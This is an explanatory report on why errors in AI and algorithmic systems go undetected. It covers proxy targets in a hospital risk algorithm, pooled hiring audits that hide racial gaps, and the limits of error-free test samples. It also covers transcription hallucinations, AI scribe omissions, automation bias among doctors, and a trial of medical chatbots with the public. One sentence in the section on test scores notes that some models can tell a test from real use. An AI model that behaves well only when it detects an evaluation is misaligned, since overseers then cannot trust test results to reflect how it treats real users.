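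In that example, the loans do not change how anyone behaves. When loans do change behavior, repeated retraining can, according to the usual theory, settle on a model that suits the population it helps to create, but only if the lender sees everyone's outcome. The three researchers propose training on the known outcomes of accepted people and on a worst case for everyone else, calculated from a range of plausible repayment rates. This keeps the model within a limited distance of the right one. In a simulated lending market, it did almost as well as a model with access to every outcome. The lender still needs a basis for choosing the plausible range, and the guarantee is weak if the lender cannot narrow that range from 0 to 100 percent.

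### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Errors can stay hidden even when no outcome is missing. Many systems predict a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, two patients might have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The other can't take time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. If a hospital uses predicted cost to decide who needs more help, an algorithm that predicts both figures to the dollar will still put the second patient behind the first. This problem remains even when prediction is perfect, unlike the conflict between fairness measures that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan described.

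In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found racial bias in a product that health systems across the United States were using. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to roughly 200 million people a year. They select patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

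The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They had each patient's score, the insurance data used to calculate it, and the next year's medical spending, which the algorithm was built to predict. They also had the hospital's health records, which the algorithm did not use. These included diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, so the researchers could compare how sick patients with the same score were. At the threshold for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers checked that the programme had not improved patients' health enough to distort the comparison.

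The bias almost disappeared when the algorithm's scores were compared with spending. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Anyone who tested the algorithm against spending, the outcome it was built to predict, would have concluded that it treated the two groups alike. The Society of Actuaries ran a similar test in 2016, evaluating the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

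Both comparisons are correct, because Black patients with a given number of chronic conditions cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Given that difference in cost, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The maker had left race out of the data, but that could not prevent the bias.

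The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This result comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps used each patient's actual health in the year that the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm would have known in advance. Readers often mistake the result for the effect of giving the algorithm a better target, as *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) does.

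To test the effect of the target itself, they trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data and looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each ranked highest:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
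| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The rise was smaller than in the simulation, but a hospital could achieve it. The patients selected for illness still accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, so the loss in identifying high-cost patients was modest. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if they had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

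### What happened to the algorithms

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker after finishing their analysis. Their paper does not name the company, but Healthcare Finance News carried a statement on the study from Optum, a large American health-services firm. The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. The paper describes a plan to include such improvements in a later version of the product, but does not show that hospitals ever received them.

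The researchers also offered other organisations free help with removing this kind of bias, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Milliman (2020), which sells another set of risk scores, tested its models for racial bias with similar measures and stressed that they do not use a patient's past costs as an input. This safeguard differs from changing the target, because a model that does not use past costs can still be trained to predict future ones.

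Spending is also the basis of much larger decisions, including payments to Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of America's public insurance for older people. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that these payments still depend on spending patterns that partly reflect poor access to care and missed diagnoses. It described a study of 4.3 million beneficiaries that tested ways of adjusting the payments for certain racial and ethnic groups. The payment formulas do not select individual patients, but they can underpay plans for members who received too little care in the past.

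*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations from December 2024, asks people who document health data to flag any label that is a proxy, such as cost used in place of need. This should help a hospital ask whether a tool relies on a proxy before buying it, but it does not measure the harm the proxy causes. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Checking the labels against other health outcomes can sometimes help, as blood tests did in the Obermeyer study.

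In other fields, a second measure may be harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police already look. Unrecorded crime has no equivalent of a laboratory test to reveal it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose a system's target, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy is a fair stand-in, because a system that accurately predicts the wrong thing can pass an audit that takes its target as given. The hospital algorithm would have passed such an audit because it predicted costs accurately.

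## How averages and small samples hide errors

An organisation can record every outcome, measure the right thing and still miss a failure by combining cases it should analyse separately. A system might be wrong 1 percent of the time for most people and 10 percent of the time for a group that makes up 4 percent of its cases. Its overall error rate would be 1.36 percent, close to the majority's 1 percent.

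Hiring is a good place to study this problem because an employer can count exactly how many applicants from each group advanced, even though nobody may ever learn which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators look for discrimination in hiring by comparing selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign under guidelines from 1978, a test known as the four-fifths rule.

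A low ratio can arise by chance, so a significance test goes with it:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is their combined selection rate. If a tool treated both groups alike, a gap large enough to make z at least 1.96 in size would occur less than 5 percent of the time. A tool has an adverse impact on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96 in size. An adverse impact is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the employer broke the law.

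The retail chain might use its tool to fill warehouse jobs and finance jobs, with 100 applicants from each of two groups for each kind of job:

| | Group X advanced | Group Y advanced | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

The chain's total passes the test easily because two failures nearly cancel out. In finance, the tool advances group X at half the rate of group Y, and in the warehouse it fails the test in the other direction, against group Y.

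Overall results can look fair even when a tool disadvantages the same group for every type of job. Suppose a hiring tool advances 60 percent of group X and 80 percent of group Y for warehouse jobs, and 15 percent of group X and 30 percent of group Y for finance jobs. If 1,800 people from group X apply for warehouse jobs and 200 for finance jobs, 1,110 of the 2,000 advance. If 1,000 people from group Y apply for each, 1,100 of the 2,000 advance. Group X comes out slightly ahead overall because most of its members applied for the jobs that were easier to get. Combining results can also make a fair tool look biased, because a group that mostly applies for very competitive jobs will have a low overall rate even if the tool treats it fairly for each job.

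Testing each job separately can reveal gaps that cancel out in the total, but it also shrinks the samples. If ten people from each group apply for finance jobs and the tool advances three from one group and six from the other, the ratio is still 0.5 but z is only 1.3. An employer with many vacancies that each attract few applicants could therefore pass the test for every job despite large gaps in all of them. Statisticians can compare the groups within each job and then combine the comparisons, which works well if the same group loses each time, but gaps in opposite directions cancel again.

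On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, had concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The National Law Review had described a plan for the change to take effect in January 2027. Employers can still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for selection procedures with a discriminatory effect, and they can still calculate the ratio, but the EEOC will no longer set a threshold for it.

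### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that averaging hides gaps in real use. It covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because a position drew 2,404 applications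 on average, and recruiters could hardly read them all.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. The models recommended 58.3 percent of White, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio, between the Black and White rates, was 0.90. With this many applications, that gap can't be chance, but it passes the rule because the ratio is above 0.8.

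Then they tested each position separately, as the guidelines require of an employer:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications that went to the positions left after correction | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
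| Applicants who tried for at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The researchers corrected their results because they ran hundreds of tests. Testing 1,000 fair positions, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce about 50 false alarms on average. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be chance and applies a stricter standard when fewer results stand out. It aims to keep false alarms to at most one in twenty of the positions it flags, on average, but it also discards some real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

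A news report and the researchers' own summary both misstate some of these numbers. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the 10.6 percent as a share of all jobs in the data, but it is a share of the 772 that the researchers could test for Black applicants. The rate among the other 974, more than half of the jobs, is unknown. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), reports that 26 percent of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 30.7 percent.

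Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, why the pooled and separate results differed. In her example, which is like the retail chain's, a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. She said the team had found roughly this pattern. The published figures suggest that dilution also mattered, probably more. Only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants after correction, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants had a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations, or 29 for every 100 Black applications to those positions. Spread over all the Black applications in the analysis, the same shortfall is seven or eight per 100.

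Sorting jobs into broad occupations still hid the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold. But 15 of the 48 positions the researchers could test in that group had an adverse impact, and eight still did after correction. Among the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering failed as a whole.

Splitting applicants by sex as well as race also raised the measured rate of adverse impact. The researchers found that 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions with an adverse impact on their group, but the figure was 44 percent for Black women and 35 percent for Black men when they were counted separately. Part of the rise comes from the comparison, because each group is compared with the most selected group, and the most selected group by race and sex has a selection rate at least as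 high as the most selected racial group.

Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes, or whether differences in suitability justified any of the gaps, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. They also don't know whom the employers finally hired. Stanford University (2026) reported that they don't know why the gaps arose either. The games contain no names or other obvious clues to race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. The study does show that there were large gaps at dozens of positions even though the overall figure was calculated correctly and looked reassuring.

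### People whom every employer rejects

When employers share a screening tool, they may repeatedly reject the same people. Averages calculated separately for each employer can also hide this kind of failure, and no single employer can detect it.

Bommasani and colleagues used one vendor's records for 156 employers to measure how often applicants were rejected for every position they applied to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4 percent of them, or about 21 people, were rejected for all ten. Most applicants (84 percent) applied only once.

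Part of the cause is that the company kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for any new application, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. Employers also shared 42 of the models, so an applicant rejected because of one model's score would get the same score at any other employer that used it.

To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited people to models that plausibly suited them, based on where similar applicants had applied, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

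It is less clear how much of this the algorithms caused. People differ in ability, and someone badly suited to office work would do poorly with many separate recruiters too. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The invented applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if each company decided independently. But the economists had designed these applicants to be about equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age, so there was less reason for one company's rejection to predict another's. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of sharing a vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

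Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten will miss out however the employers choose. When employers share a ranking and one hires the top candidate, the next candidate moves to the top of the list for the rest. A shared algorithm may change who misses out, but they see no general reason to expect it to exclude a whole racial group more often than a mix of algorithms would. They concede that a mix would get more people hired if every employer hired anyone above a fixed score, but only because that hiring rule assumes more jobs.

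In Hedden and Raghavan's model, employers hire straight from a complete ranking, whereas pymetrics only determined whose application a recruiter was likely to read. Still, their argument is a good reason not to read the 10 percent or the 4 percent as a number of people made unemployed. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because its ranking directly determines the results. The pymetrics data partly support this, since no employer could have found these patterns in its own files and the vendor held all the records in one place.

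### Missing race data and borrowed records

The four-fifths test requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. In the pymetrics data, about 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, in some cases because the employer had not let pymetrics ask. The researchers did not guess the missing data. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, following the EEOC's guidance, and they expect their results to understate total adverse impact. This is very likely right for the number of people affected, since many Black and Asian applicants must be among those with no recorded race. The percentages could be off in either direction if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

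Official data on race are also getting scarcer. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted to end the yearly reports in which large companies list their workers by race and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports cover only employees, so they do not show whom a screening tool rejected, but investigators used them to decide where to look. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that it can still demand such data in an investigation.

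The study was possible only because pymetrics agreed to it. The contract, which Bommasani and colleagues reprint, gave the company 30 days to review a paper and remove confidential information, but no power to veto or edit the findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problem at once and have its efforts described in the publication. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers could not share the data, and their access ended in December 2025, so another team wanting to check the results would have to ask the company for access. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing anything.

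The findings appeared in May 2026, more than three years after the last application in the data. By then pymetrics had a new owner, Harver, which did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. The results cover the models' behavior only up to 2022, so they don't show whether the gaps remain. The researchers want auditors to test each position separately, but official guidance for New York City's law on hiring audits appears to call for pooling the data.

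### When no errors turn up

Many of the worst failures are so rare that a test can easily contain none of them. If a hospital checks 300 summaries written by a language model and finds no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1 in 100.

That figure comes from a short calculation. If each case independently has a chance p of containing an error, the chance that n cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95 percent of the time:

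(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean cases the bound is 1 percent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 percent. The hospital would need about 30,000 clean cases to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Checking them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

Even a good system would often fail this test. If its true error rate were 1 in 20,000, half the hospital's limit, it would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further errors, to support the same claim.

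The hospital needs far more cases to get the same assurance for a small group. If the group makes up 4 percent of its cases, the hospital needs 30,000 clean cases from that group, and therefore about 750,000 cases in all. If it knows which group a patient belongs to for only 40 percent of patients, roughly the share of pymetrics applicants with a recorded race, the total rises to almost 1.9 million. A hospital that can pick out the group's cases in advance needs to check only those 30,000, but a small hospital may not see that many such patients in decades.

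Whether the assurance is worth this trouble depends on how serious the error is. A rate of one in 10,000 would be tolerable for clumsy phrasing in an email but alarming for a wrong drug dose.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that the checker notices every error. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Thirty thousand summaries from one ward, written from similar notes, contain much less information than 30,000 from across the country. And if checkers catch only half of the errors, a clean result from 30,000 cases supports a bound of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The same applies to automatic graders, which can check that many outputs with little effort but also miss errors.

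## Why users, reviewers and pre-release tests miss errors

People who check a language model's output miss many of its mistakes because the mistakes read as smoothly as the correct text around them. When older dictation software got a word wrong, it often printed nonsense that any reader could spot, whereas newer systems can print a clear, grammatical sentence that nobody spoke.

### Fluent inventions

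The best-known example is Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive that includes many speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences absent from the audio, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts. Of these made-up passages, 38 percent were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority.

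*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses. People who speak haltingly are therefore probably more exposed to it. In a later test by Barański and colleagues, a newer version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of recordings that contained no speech. The usual score for transcription software could not have revealed this, because it compares the transcript with the words spoken and so works only on recordings that contain speech.

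A reader has to go back to the recording to confirm that a sentence in a transcript is invented, and people use transcription software to avoid listening to recordings.

### What clinical notes leave out

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

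| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real content wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another left out what the patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. A doctor who rereads the first draft can see the mention of diabetes and question it, but has to remember what the patient said to notice what is missing from the second.

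The doctors in the pilot typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, without checking it against a recording, so they probably missed some omissions. The true rate may therefore be above 18 percent. The doctors were also volunteers who knew they were looking for errors, which should have made them more careful than usual.

In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the software's words and left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unchanged. Leaving a draft unchanged isn't necessarily careless, because 68 percent of the assessed drafts had no faults. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one doctor to 69.3 percent for another, probably because the doctors differed as well as the drafts.

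Comparing notes with their source gives a more reliable count of errors. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The clinicians found an invention rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent, and judged that 44 percent of the inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment. At 1.47 percent per sentence, about one 20-sentence note in four would contain at least one invention, if inventions were independent.

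AI scribes can make few omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that could see as well as hear simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong when checked against a human's record. Ten were omissions and 36 were incorrect entries, including one that recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

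Clinics that adopt these tools rarely check them this way. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a rollout in which doctors audited a random selection of their own notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial at another hospital, where 47 percent of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings. Such a survey can count only the errors that staff noticed.

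### When reviewers defer to the machine

Reviewers can also accept a visible mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. The review cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

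Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

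Graders who did not know which doctors had received the errors gave those doctors an average of 73.3 percent and the others 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the doctors who received the errors lost about 28 points on each of those. Because both groups used AI, the trial can't show how much of the gap came from following bad advice and how much from lacking good advice.

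A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that doctors reviewed AI recommendations better when given information about the AI's reliability. This time all 72 doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings of the recommendation by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can warn doctors only about errors that the other models detect, so a recommendation would get a green light if all three made the same mistake.

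Citations to medical sources are another common safeguard. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

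Doctors gave up right answers far more often when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. Still, a careful reader could plausibly accept a wrong answer because a citation seems to support it.

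The format of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but the model itself was also more often right when it reasoned step by step. On cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed its first choice far more often if it came in a ranked list than in either of the other formats.

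Review also takes effort, and some errors are harder to find than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The workers caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as a mistyped digit, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. They spent about 55 seconds on each suggestion, whether it was correct or wrong. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference.

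Some of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A recruiter who must write a justification for every applicant she takes out of the retail chain's reject pile has a similar reason to leave applicants there.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and a sample from the US Military Academy both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples switched from a right judgment to a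 wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments and from wrong to right in 29.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A deployer therefore can't assume that human review will remove most errors or that it is useless, and has to test its own staff by planting some known errors and counting how many they catch.

### A trial of chatbots with ordinary users

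Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no professional reviewer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people manage without one. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom up to two of ten short scenarios about falling ill in everyday life. Participants had to choose a response, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best response to each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

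The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model 600 times.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
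|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best response | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

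The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group did. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing the best response. Across all four groups, people chose it 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

Much of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing information, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how the model could reply.

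Users also had trouble telling the models' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of the suggestions were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7 percent were correct, barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

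The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Some users did notice a model's mistakes and steer the conversation away from them.

The participants were not ill, and a frightened person might question a chatbot more carefully than they did, or less. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a web search works well. Chatbots might have a larger advantage with rare diseases.

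### Why test scores did not predict the result

The three models would have looked ready for patients if judged by an ordinary exam. Bean and colleagues gave them 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60 percent pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80 percent on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the matching scenario right. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and requires one answer, so it doesn't test either stage where the conversations failed.

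Many developers test a model by having a second language model play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues tried this, their simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best response or none did. They had trouble naming a condition in different scenarios than real people did.

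Tests with less cooperative simulated users might catch more errors. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, an ordinary simulated conversation changed six models' diagnostic accuracy by no more than six percentage points compared with a single complete question, but accuracy dropped markedly when the simulated patients showed cognitive biases. Researchers would still have to check that these simulated patients make the same mistakes as real ones.

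An artificial test can also make a system look worse than it is. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) dispute Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. They object that in the test the chatbot had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions, which is not how patients use it.

Some models can also tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that users adapt their questions and expectations after release, as they get used to a model. The paper describes fixed question sets as a necessary starting point but insufficient for validating real-world performance.

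### Whether newer models do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. Newer models may well ask better questions and give clearer advice, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison between the model alone, people using it, and a control group.

Several studies of newer models cover part of it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested systems that mostly came out between March 2025 and March 2026. The chatbots underrated 5.5 percent of psychiatric emergencies, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Of all their errors, 97 percent were recommendations for more urgent care than necessary. But the chatbots received each case in a single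 message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained every relevant fact. That resembles the "model alone" condition in the Bean study, and the researchers call for tests in which the chatbot has to draw the facts out.

*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 real users to one of five AI assistants in the Fitbit app. It measured the quality of the assistants' diagnoses, but not what users decided to do.

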